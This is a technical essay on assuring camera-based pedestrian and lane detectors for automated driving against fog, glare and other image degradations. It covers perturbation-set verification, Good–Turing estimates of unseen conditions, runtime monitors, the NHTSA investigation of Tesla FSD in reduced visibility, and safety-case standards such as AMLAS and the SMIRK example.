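An engineer who calculated the error only at full strength would have passed the network in both conditions. As with artificial rain, the largest error did not occur at the most severe setting, although the result for fog is barely above the tolerance. On the other road, which was a highway, no single strength gave a larger error than full strength in any of the six cases.

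The results are weaker evidence that a car can pass its driving tests and fail between them. This car left its lane on every simulated lap in full-strength fog and low sun, so ordinary tests had already exposed the problem, and Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven it at intermediate strengths. They attribute the failures to the larger errors at those strengths, but that doesn't explain failures at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance. More likely, the camera's view changes once the car starts to drift, and the calculation doesn't include those views.

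Verification can also be too strict. A network trained on all the conditions stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The calculation allows the strength of the condition to differ at each of 133 positions, about 14 metres apart. In the worst combination, every change pushes the steering the same way and the error reaches about 1.2 times the tolerance, but real fog is unlikely to vary in exactly this pattern.

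Testing every combination of ten strengths at 133 positions would take 10^133 drives, while the calculation takes a few minutes. The calculation is fast because the error is an average over positions, so the verifier can find the worst case at each position separately and add them up. It uses 16 intervals of strength per position, or 2,128 in total. This shortcut doesn't work for fog and lens dirt in the same image, because their effects on the network can depend on each other.

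The blend also differs from thinner fog. By Koschmieder's law, fog with a visibility of 100 metres leaves 9% of the contrast at 80 metres. A half-strength blend with the clear image leaves 55%, while fog of half the density leaves 30%. The blend therefore makes distant objects too easy to see, and a proof that covers every blend doesn't cover every density of fog.

Ghalan and colleagues tried modelling fog with Koschmieder's law, and the results matched the simulator's fog images fairly well. They abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to this fog than to the simulator's. They also left out rain, because the simulator renders it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

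### Learning the range from pairs of images

Engineers could also let a program learn the range of alterations from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of images of the same scene, one clean (x) and one altered (x̃). They train a generator g, a network that takes the clean image and a short list of numbers z and produces an altered version. The learned set for an image x is:

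S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

The radius ε limits the size of z. A small change in z usually makes a small change in the image, so the set also includes images between the training examples, such as a mixture of fog and blur. Wong and Kolter propose two conditions for a good set:

- necessary subset: for each real pair, S(x) contains an image that is very close to x̃
- sufficient likelihood: if the program draws z at random, it is reasonably likely to produce images like x̃.

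The necessary subset condition makes the set suitable for worst-case tests because it ensures that the set includes real alterations. The condition is not enough by itself, since a set of all possible images would meet it perfectly. The sufficient likelihood condition matters for average-case tests and for training. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a kind of generator, meets both conditions if it is trained well enough.

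The tests used CIFAR-10 with 12 of the usual blur, weather and digital corruptions at the highest severity. For the worst case, a program searched the learned set for the image most likely to fool the classifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training images | Clean images | The 12 corruptions | Three new corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
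| Clean only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| The 12 corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst images found in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

The classifier trained on the 12 corruptions correctly classified 87.7% of images with those corruptions, but only 17.8% in the worst case at the larger radius. A classifier can therefore do well on a fixed list of conditions and still fail seriously between and around them. Some of the worst-case images may be mixtures that no real condition produces, so the 17.8% isn't an estimate of performance in use. The search may also have missed worse images.

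The learned set doesn't contain everything it was trained to represent. The larger radius corresponds to the 75th percentile of the values of z for corrupted images, so a quarter of these images have values beyond it.

Wong and Kolter also used photographs of a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting, to train networks that label the materials in a scene. Compared with training on the photographs themselves, training on the worst lighting in the learned set raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under the ordinary range of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

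Cars rarely record suitable pairs, because the street changes between a clear drive and a foggy one. Even ACDC, which matches each bad-weather image with a clear view of the same place, takes the two from separate drives. Ghalan and colleagues rejected it because the paired images differ in traffic and viewpoint as well as weather. A fixed roadside camera would keep the viewpoint the same, but the traffic would still change. Wong and Kolter report that Robey and colleagues developed a similar approach in 2020 that translates images from one dataset to another and doesn't need pairs. Without pairs, it is less clear which differences between the datasets the program has learned.

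Both conditions apply only to the kinds of alteration in the data. A set learned from fog and dusk may contain every mixture of the two, but the proofs do not imply that it contains the effects of a scratched lens.

### Distances that depend on direction

The methods described so far start with a known kind of alteration. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) instead try to include every alteration that leaves the correct answer unchanged, whatever its cause. The usual measures of distance between images are poor at distinguishing these alterations from ones that change the answer, because heavy noise can leave a rose recognisable while a pixel change of the same size in another direction can turn it into a different object.

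Their measure, projected displacement, depends on how far a change moves an image towards images of other classes. For an image x and a change δ, it is:

threat(x, δ) = the largest value of max(0, δ·u) ÷ (β × distance to x′)

Here x′ is a training image of another class, u is the direction from x to x′, and δ·u is how far the change moves x in that direction. The experiments use β = ½ and 50 images from each of the other classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the program checks 49,950 directions for each image.

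Suppose the nearest image of another class is 10 units away. A change of 4 units straight towards it has a threat of 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and a change of 6 units has a threat of 1.2, above the limit of 1. A change of 8 units at right angles to that direction has a threat of 0 from this image, even though it alters the pixels more.

Muthukumar and colleagues prove that if the exact boundaries between classes were known, a perfect classifier would give the same answer for every change below the limit. The proof doesn't carry over to the version they use, because the program estimates the boundaries from training images and β = ½ is a rule of thumb.

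In tests of synthetic corruptions on 5,000 ImageNet images, noise, blur and compression mostly had a low measured threat, even when they changed the pixels a lot. Severe weather and digital corruptions had a high threat, which the researchers attribute to the loss of most of the information in the image. Another likely reason is that fog and low contrast move an image towards plain grey, and so part of the way towards many images of other classes.

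In driving, a test set that stopped at the limit would exclude much of the severe fog and snow, even though the pedestrian is still there and the car still has to respond. The measure also needs adapting for a detector, which doesn't assign one class to a whole image. The most dangerous direction for a pedestrian detector leads to an image of the same street without the pedestrian, and an ordinary training set contains few pairs of street images with and without a pedestrian.

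## Conditions outside the tested set: estimating and detecting them

The car will sometimes meet conditions outside the perturbation set, however carefully engineers choose the perturbations. Premise 6 is that these conditions are rare, or that they are detected before they cause harm. Engineers can estimate how rare they are from a log of the conditions their cars have met. To detect them, engineers can add a monitor, a program that checks during the drive whether the sensor readings are good enough to rely on.

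### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

Suppose the team behind the pedestrian detector sends out a test fleet and logs every episode in which something degrades the camera image. They sort the episodes into kinds, such as thin fog at night or mud on the left of the windscreen. In this invented example, the log has 2,000 episodes, and 14 kinds occur in it exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next episode is of a kind missing from the log:

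chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of episodes = 14 ÷ 2,000 = 0.7%

This works because we can treat an episode picked at random from the log as if it came last. It would have been new only if no other episode in the log is of the same kind, which is true of 14 of the 2,000 episodes.

The algebra gives the same result. Let p be the chance that an episode is of a particular kind. The chance that this kind is absent from n episodes and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n episodes is n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two expressions are almost equal for each kind, and so are their sums over all kinds. The engineers don't need to know how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

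*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) derives the expected squared error of this estimate. When the unseen kinds are all rare, the typical error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂) ÷ n, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice. If six kinds occurred twice in the log, the error is √26 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.25 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

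Even at 0.7%, if each car has 200 degraded episodes a year, a fleet of 10,000 cars will have about 14,000 episodes a year of kinds missing from the log.

This is not the same as the chance of missing a pedestrian. The detector may cope well with a new kind of degradation, and it may fail in a familiar one. A kind that occurs only once in the log also gives the engineers very little to test on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate from kinds with no examples to kinds with too few. Suppose the engineers want at least three examples of each kind, and five kinds occur exactly three times. The standard extension of the Good–Turing formula gives the chance that the next episode is of a kind with fewer than three examples:

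(14 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 5) ÷ 2,000 = 2.05%

That is about three times the chance of an entirely new kind.

The usual formula also assumes that the engineers fix the length of the log in advance. In practice, they may check the estimate every week and stop when it falls below their target. This is most likely to happen after a lucky run with few new kinds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a different estimator, with a guarantee that holds no matter when the engineers stop.

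### How long it takes to see every kind

A related calculation starts from a known number of kinds and asks how many episodes it takes to see them all. Mathematicians call it the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of picture cards. Suppose there are 50 equally common kinds. Once the log contains k of them, the chance that the next episode is new is (50 − k) ÷ 50, so the average wait for a new kind is 50 ÷ (50 − k) episodes. Adding up all the waits gives:

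50/50 + 50/49 + 50/48 + … + 50/1 ≈ 225 episodes

The last kind alone takes 50 episodes on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing every kind, the engineers need about 340 episodes. If some kinds are rarer than others, seeing them all takes longer, because the wait depends mostly on the rarest one. If one of the 50 kinds makes up only one episode in 1,000, the average number of episodes needed to see every kind rises to just over 1,000.

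Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, used this calculation to decide when a company has recorded enough driving. They worked with types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or a car cutting in, but engineers could apply the same method to kinds of degradation:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and count how often each occurs.
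2. Add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a chosen probability, and scale the other probabilities down to make room for it.
3. Simulate random draws until every type, including the imaginary one, has come up. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws that is enough in, say, 99% of the simulations.
5. Stop recording if the company already has more scenarios than this and none of them was of a new type.

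The table gives some of their results. They made up both sets of known types but based the shape of the city set on real data.

| Known types | Rarest known type | Imaginary type | Scenarios needed, 95% | Scenarios needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 motorway types | 1 in 333 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| 45 motorway types | 1 in 333 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,312 | 46,561 |
| 45 motorway types | 1 in 333 | 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |
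| 30 city types | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 46,007 | 62,250 |
| 30 city types | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 47,876 | 63,862 |

In the motorway rows, the imaginary type is the rarest, so the required number of scenarios depends almost entirely on it, and a short formula gives nearly the same result as the simulation. The chance of missing a type of probability p in S scenarios is (1 − p)^S. Setting this chance to 1% for a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios gives S = 46,049, close to the simulated 46,561. Allowing a 5% chance of missing a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 gives 299,572, so the published figure of 333,595 looks about 11% too high. In the city rows, half of the known types are already very rare, so the requirement stays high even when the imaginary type is fairly common.

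The motorway example assumes 50,000 recorded scenarios, more than the 46,561 required. Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no undiscovered type is as common as 1 in 10,000. The calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, that if one such type existed, there is a 99% probability that the recordings would have contained it. If there were 200 such types, one or two would probably still be missing.

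The method also sets no limit on the number of types rarer than 1 in 10,000, or on their combined share of driving. The Good–Turing estimate is better for the combined share because it covers everything unseen.

### Why both calculations can be too optimistic

Both calculations depend on how the engineers divide episodes into kinds. Here are four ways to divide the same 2,000 episodes, again with invented figures.

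| Division | Kinds seen once | Estimated chance of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| By weather only | 0 | 0% |
| By cause and time of day | 14 | 0.7% |
| By cause, time of day, severity and direction of the light | 160 | 8% |
| Every episode is its own kind | 2,000 | 100% |

All of these figures are correct, because each measures something different. The most useful way to divide episodes into kinds is to group those that affect the detector in about the same way, so that a test on one provides evidence about the others. Engineers can find that division only by measuring the detector, for example with overlapping scores.

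The division also made a large difference with real recordings. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a network to sort scenes from German motorways into a chosen number of categories, then applied the method of Hauer and colleagues with a 95% threshold.

| Categories | Scenes needed, imaginary type 1 in 1,000 | Scenes needed, imaginary type 1 in 100,000 |
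|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes. With an imaginary type that occurs in 1 in 1,000 scenes, the same recordings are therefore complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of types hardly matters. Roßberg and colleagues attribute their different result to the rare categories that a finer division creates. When the imaginary type is very rare, as in the last column, it again determines the result, and the number of categories no longer matters.

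Their figures are approximate because they ran far fewer simulations than their own error limit required. They also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not on a real motorway. A more basic problem is that their network assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so a scene unlike any before it would join one of the 64 and not be counted as new. To use such a program for this purpose, the engineers would have to add a rule that sets aside scenes too far from every category.

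Episodes are also not independent. Bad weather lasts for hours and affects many cars at once, so a single dust storm might put ten episodes in the log. Dust storms then no longer count as a kind seen only once, although the fleet has met just one. The engineers can reduce this error by counting days instead of episodes. Suppose the 2,000 episodes come from 200 days, and 24 kinds occurred on only one day. The estimate is then 24 ÷ 200 = 0.12 new kinds per day, or about one every eight days. Counting episodes, at ten a day, would have given 0.07 new kinds per day. Days are not fully independent either, since wildfire smoke can last for weeks.

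The log also leaves out episodes that nobody noticed. If the fleet saves a recording only when the safety driver brakes, a film of grease that would make the detector miss people goes unrecorded when the pavement is empty. The 0.7% then applies only to the kinds of trouble that make drivers brake. One remedy is to save a random sample of ordinary driving and have people look through it, which is slow but doesn't depend on anyone noticing the problem at the time.

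Lastly, the estimate assumes that the next episode comes from the same environment as the earlier ones. Hauer and colleagues warn that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal the scenarios that are common in mountains. Old recordings are also unlikely to reveal the conditions that become common after the manufacturer moves the camera or a town replaces its street lamps. After any such change in environment, the engineers should start a new log, or at least check whether new kinds of conditions appear faster than the estimate from the old log.

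### When rare conditions dominate the risk

Safety teams often reduce unknown hazards by repeatedly searching for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that set off hazardous behaviour in a system that has no fault. They fix the problem each condition causes and add the condition to a catalogue. Koopman and Wagner argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that this may not be enough if triggering conditions have a heavy tail, meaning that a very large number of extremely rare conditions together make up much of the risk. A team may then lack the resources to find enough of them, even if all its evidence about the known hazards is good.

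A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Two cars start with the same overall rate of dangerous failures. Each team drives its car for a million hours and fixes every hazard it encounters.

| | Few common hazards | Many rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hazards | 100 | 1 million |
| How often each one occurs | Once in 100,000 hours | Once in 1 billion hours |
| Dangerous failures before testing | One in 1,000 hours | One in 1,000 hours |
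| Hazards found and repaired | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Dangerous failures after testing | One in 22 million hours | One in 1,001 hours |

The second team repaired ten times as many hazards, but the car is hardly any safer. An assessor who counted the entries in each catalogue would still be more impressed by the second team's. The assessor could see the difference with the Good–Turing method, because nearly all of the second team's hazards occurred exactly once. About 1,000 hazards seen once in a million hours means that the car still meets a new hazard about once every 1,000 hours. The team can use this estimate to tell that rare hazards remain, but not to find out what they are.

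Koopman and Wagner state the argument as a possibility, and some systems will have heavier tails than others. The tail seems likely to be heavy for a system that has to understand everything on the road, because a car can meet an endless variety of strange objects and behaviour. Degraded images may be less of a problem, because many causes have the same effect on the image and one repair can deal with thousands of them. In the table, each of the second team's repairs removed only one hazard. If each had removed 500, the team would have dealt with a large part of the tail.

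A safe response can also work for hazards that nobody has identified. Slowing down in poor visibility helps in fog, smoke and dust, provided the system detects the poor visibility.

### Detecting poor input during the drive

A runtime monitor can detect conditions outside the tested set by measuring the image's contrast or sharpness, or by calculating how far the network's features lie from those of the training images. If the car has a second kind of sensor, the monitor can also check whether the two disagree, for example when radar detects a vehicle that the camera doesn't show. When the monitor detects such conditions, the car slows down, stops or hands control to the driver.

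A monitor that recognises every fog bank can still fail to prevent crashes if it reacts too late. Suppose it takes one second to recognise fog, the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to brake, and the brakes decelerate the car at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres before the alert, another 21 metres before the driver brakes and 14 metres while braking, or 49 metres in all. At 100 km/h, the total is about 125 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, an alert one second after the car enters the fog at that speed is too late to avoid a stopped vehicle at the limit of visibility.

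It also has to avoid false alarms. In the next example, also invented, the detector is unreliable during 100 of 10,000 minutes of driving.

| Monitor setting | Unreliable minutes flagged | Unreliable minutes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 198 |
| Less sensitive | 70 | 30 | 20 |

At the sensitive setting, the monitor raises an alert in only 2% of reliable minutes, but about two in three alerts are still false, so drivers may learn to ignore them. The less sensitive setting gives fewer false alerts but misses six times as many unreliable minutes.

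A monitor also makes the argument for coverage partly circular. Engineers add it because the detector will meet conditions outside the tested set, but they also need a set of conditions to test the monitor in. If they develop and test it with fog, glare and dust, they don't know whether it recognises smoke. The questions about lists, resemblance and severity therefore apply to the monitor too.

The usual reply is that recognising a poor image may be easier than interpreting one. In fog, the monitor only has to detect that the distant part of the image has lost contrast, without finding a pedestrian or identifying the cause. The same check could work for smoke or a greasy windscreen. Mistakes on the cautious side also do less harm, unless they become so frequent that drivers ignore the warnings.

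I see no reason to reject this reply for degradations that affect the whole image, but it has limits elsewhere. A reflection on the windscreen can cause a false pedestrian detection in a sharp image, and a low sun may hide one person while leaving the rest of the street clear. The monitor also has to predict when this detector will fail, which is different from measuring image quality. RT-DETR, for instance, failed even at the mildest level of darkness in the drone study, where a monitor that reacted only to images people find too dark might have given no warning.

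Engineers can estimate how well a monitor detects unfamiliar kinds of degradation by leaving out one kind at a time. For example, they develop the monitor without any examples of dust, test it on dust, and repeat this for each of the other kinds. Suppose it flags 95% of familiar episodes but only 60% of those from the kinds left out. Then 60% is the better guess for kinds missing from the log. In the fleet with 14,000 such episodes a year, the monitor would miss about 5,600 of them. This is still a guess, because engineers can only leave out kinds they know about.

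### The US investigation of Tesla's system

A US investigation of Tesla concerns this kind of monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires constant supervision by the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, is examining how FSD behaves when glare, fog or dust reduces visibility.

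| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to replace cameras and radar with cameras alone, and develops a system to detect degraded camera input |
| 28 November 2023 | A Tesla using FSD has a fatal crash in reduced visibility |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports this crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins to develop an update to the detection system |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
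| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed information request |

NHTSA opened its investigation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024) after four crashes, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. By the time NHTSA upgraded it (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026), it covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million vehicles. The 3.2 million figure is the number of vehicles with FSD, not the number with an observed failure.

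In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and updated versions of the detection system, and plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

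Glare, fog and dust are not part of any heavy tail, and most engineers would put at least glare and fog on a first list of degradations for a car camera. If the findings hold up, Tesla's list therefore probably included these conditions. It is more likely that Tesla tested them at the wrong severities, set the alert threshold too high, or accepted alerts that came too late.

The crashes don't show how often the monitor works. When it recognises fog in time and the driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate, so a collection of crashes contains mostly failures. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but calculating a failure rate would also require the mileage in fog, glare and dust.

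Tesla concluded that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This suggests that it would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA also refers to a claim from Tesla's April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. If this means using more of the sensor's raw signal, it could plausibly help in glare, where ordinary image processing may discard detail in very bright areas. It would help less in thick fog, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera.

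Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting in part of the period. A crash is much easier to notice than a harmless failure to detect a pedestrian, so a log of degraded episodes built from the same data could have larger gaps.

It also weakens an argument that Tesla has made. In a post that NHTSA lists in its July letter, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The mileage answers part of the heavy-tail argument, because at about 206 million miles a day the fleet meets a condition that occurs once in a billion miles about every five days. But the company has to recognise the condition in its data,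 label it and test the system on it before the mileage improves safety.

### What NHTSA has asked for

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the regulator asks for much of the evidence that an assessor would need to judge the monitor. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Among other things, NHTSA wants:

- the size of the training, validation and test datasets for two versions of the monitor, and how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust
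- the number of correct alerts, false alarms and misses, and the thresholds Tesla chose
- the time from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and until it alerts the driver
- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards
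- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

These questions are well chosen. The answer to the one about false braking, for instance, would show whether Tesla had made the monitor less sensitive, as in the second row of the invented example. But even full answers would leave gaps. The dataset counts cover only fog, glare and airborne dust, the conditions of the known crashes, so they would not show how many examples of smoke the monitor learned from. NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, but the answer can include only conditions that someone has already discovered.

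The investigation's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights may clear general rain and darkness, so the definition may exclude both. They still belong on the list for the pedestrian detector, because headlights do not restore all the information an image loses in darkness.

### Tesla's position and the missing test records

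Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Ott (2026) reports this general position in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, which covers a separate investigation of FSD. On this view, the driver is the safeguard when the cameras fail, and a late alert does not remove the driver's duty to watch the road.

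This argument is somewhat convincing for fog, which the driver can see as well as the camera can. It is less convincing for glare, because a driver with a sun visor may see the road clearly and not know that the sun has blinded the camera. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had inhibited FSD or that they needed to intervene. Its letter also quotes public statements that could have encouraged this, such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

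Low sun may also weaken the second safeguard. According to Digital Trends (2026), Tesla's owner's manual states that the cabin camera will not monitor the driver if sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Drivers put on sunglasses in the same low sun that dazzles the forward cameras. Unless another check takes over, such as one for hands on the wheel, low sun could therefore disable both the detector and the check on the driver who should take over from it. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the risk.

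All of NHTSA's findings are provisional. An upgrade to an engineering analysis means the agency has found enough to suggest a safety problem may be real, not that it has established a defect. In October 2026, Digital Trends still listed the case as an engineering analysis and did not report any later step or whether Tesla had answered the July request.

Very little of the evidence is public. After the upgrade, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation. Nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. NHTSA's published summaries don't describe which conditions Tesla tested, whether it used synthetic corruptions or real recordings, how severe they were, or what result counted as a pass. The crashes therefore aren't evidence for or against synthetic corruption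 testing as a method. We can't tell from the public documents whether Tesla never tested the monitor in dense fog, tested it and missed the problem, or saw the problem and accepted it.

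## Making the case to an assessor

An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent engineer, has to decide whether the evidence for the six premises is good enough. Manufacturers usually present it in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For the pedestrian detector, they might be:

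- claim: the detector finds at least 95% of the people within 30 metres in fog
- evidence: in a test in real fog, it found 295 of 300 people
- argument: the people and the fog in the test were typical of those the car will meet, so the result also applies on the road.

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. A video of the detector repeatedly missing people in fog would contradict the claim, and wrong labels in the test images would undermine the evidence. The argument can also fail when the labels and the count are correct, for example if all 300 people walked past on one morning in the same thin fog. Most disputes about coverage are of this last kind, because both sides can accept the test results and still disagree about what they imply for other conditions. A good safety case lists the known defeaters and either answers each one or marks it as unresolved.

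### What the guidance leaves to the engineer

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for building a safety case for a learned component. The process has six stages, from scoping to deployment, and each ends with a template argument for the engineer to fill in. The safety requirements must include robustness, which means performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but resemble them. The guidance gives flooded roads and sensor failure as examples.

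AMLAS also has rules for the verification data, the images used in the final test. The people who collect these images should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, concentrating on difficult conditions inside the operating domain, including rare combinations. They must hide the images from the developers, who could otherwise fix the failures on those particular images without fixing the general weakness.

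Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking that data are complete by dividing each condition into levels and looking for combinations with no data. In their example, a system must recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. They accept that most real systems will have gaps, and ask the engineer to explain why the gaps don't matter. When a condition varies continuously, the engineer must also justify the choice of levels.

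These are the right questions for premises 1 and 5, but AMLAS doesn't include a way to calculate the answers. The engineer decides how many images each combination needs, how fine the levels should be and what score is high enough, then records the reasons in a log.

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault, approaches coverage through scenarios. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the process from a draft of the standard. Engineers identify the hazards and the triggering conditions that could cause them, and change the system if its response to those conditions is unacceptable. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, adding any they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and accept the risk if it is small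 enough.

This final estimate corresponds to premise 6. According to Borg and colleagues, standards of this kind leave each organisation to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. A manufacturer could use the Good–Turing estimate, but an assessor would then have to check how the manufacturer had sorted the episodes into kinds.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft listed data quality and completeness, testing, and the evidence for an assurance argument among its subjects. The document covers machine learning in general without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks, so it is unlikely to specify how many foggy images a given detector needs. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800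 for ML components* (2025) applies it to a learned object detector and shows how the steps lead to an assurance argument, though the example doesn't address every requirement.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for data that are both complete and representative over the ODD. Data are complete if they include every part of the ODD, and representative if conditions occur in about the same proportions as in use. Meeting both requirements can take a lot of data. Suppose 2% of landings take place in fog, and engineers want 300 foggy landings to test a runway detector. A representative dataset would need 15,000 landings. A smaller dataset with a larger share of foggy landings would test fog just as well, but the detector's average score on it would not predict average performance in use unless the engineers reweighted the results.

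Neither term specifies an amount, since the engineer still has to choose which conditions to count and how many examples each needs. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), EASA's first concept paper gave guidance on Level 1 applications, in which machine learning assists a human. EASA has since extended the guidance to systems that work with a human as a team.

A parking system and a motorway system need different amounts of evidence, so a single prescribed number would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. Without a prescribed number, however, two manufacturers can follow the same guidance and do very different amounts of testing.

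### SMIRK, a safety case anyone can read

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, because they found no public example of a complete safety case for a learned driving component. It runs only in a simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK passes the camera image to a pedestrian detector, YOLOv5. If YOLOv5 finds a person, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does.

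They deliberately chose a very narrow ODD:

- a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through open green fields
- a maximum speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic
- at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h
- clear daytime weather, with the sun overhead and no dirt on the sensors.

This excludes fog, rain, snow, darkness, low sun and dirty lenses. The system also isn't designed to detect people sitting or lying on the road.

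The test data came from the simulator. Eight human figures each followed 616 routes, which varied in speed, direction and distance from the car. Five geometric shapes, such as cones and spheres, crossed the road as objects the car should not brake for. Three of the figures appeared in the training data and two in the developers' own tests. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the 208,884 verification images, which engineers from another company used for the final test. This separation is a sensible precaution, because the detector could not pass by memorising the figures it was trained on.

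The robustness requirements concern the person's pose, size and appearance. One also requires the component to perform well in every situation within the ODD, but the ODD includes only one kind of weather, so no corruption tests were required. The table gives the results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| People detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
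| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row has two limits because the paper's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while its table of results allows 3%. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, which is correct only if 3% is the intended limit.

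Without the anomaly detector, the system had too many false detections to pass. Adding it removed 307 of these within 80 metres, but it also rejected 2,762 correct detections of people, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were images of the construction worker. The anomaly detector's training data included no one dressed like him, so it probably treated him as an unfamiliar object. Borg and colleagues' log of erroneous behaviour lists children and partly hidden people but not this result.

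In the driving tests, the car braked for the worker and avoided a collision in all four scenarios that included him. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 scenarios with pedestrians. In the other two, the person started only 15 or 20 metres ahead.

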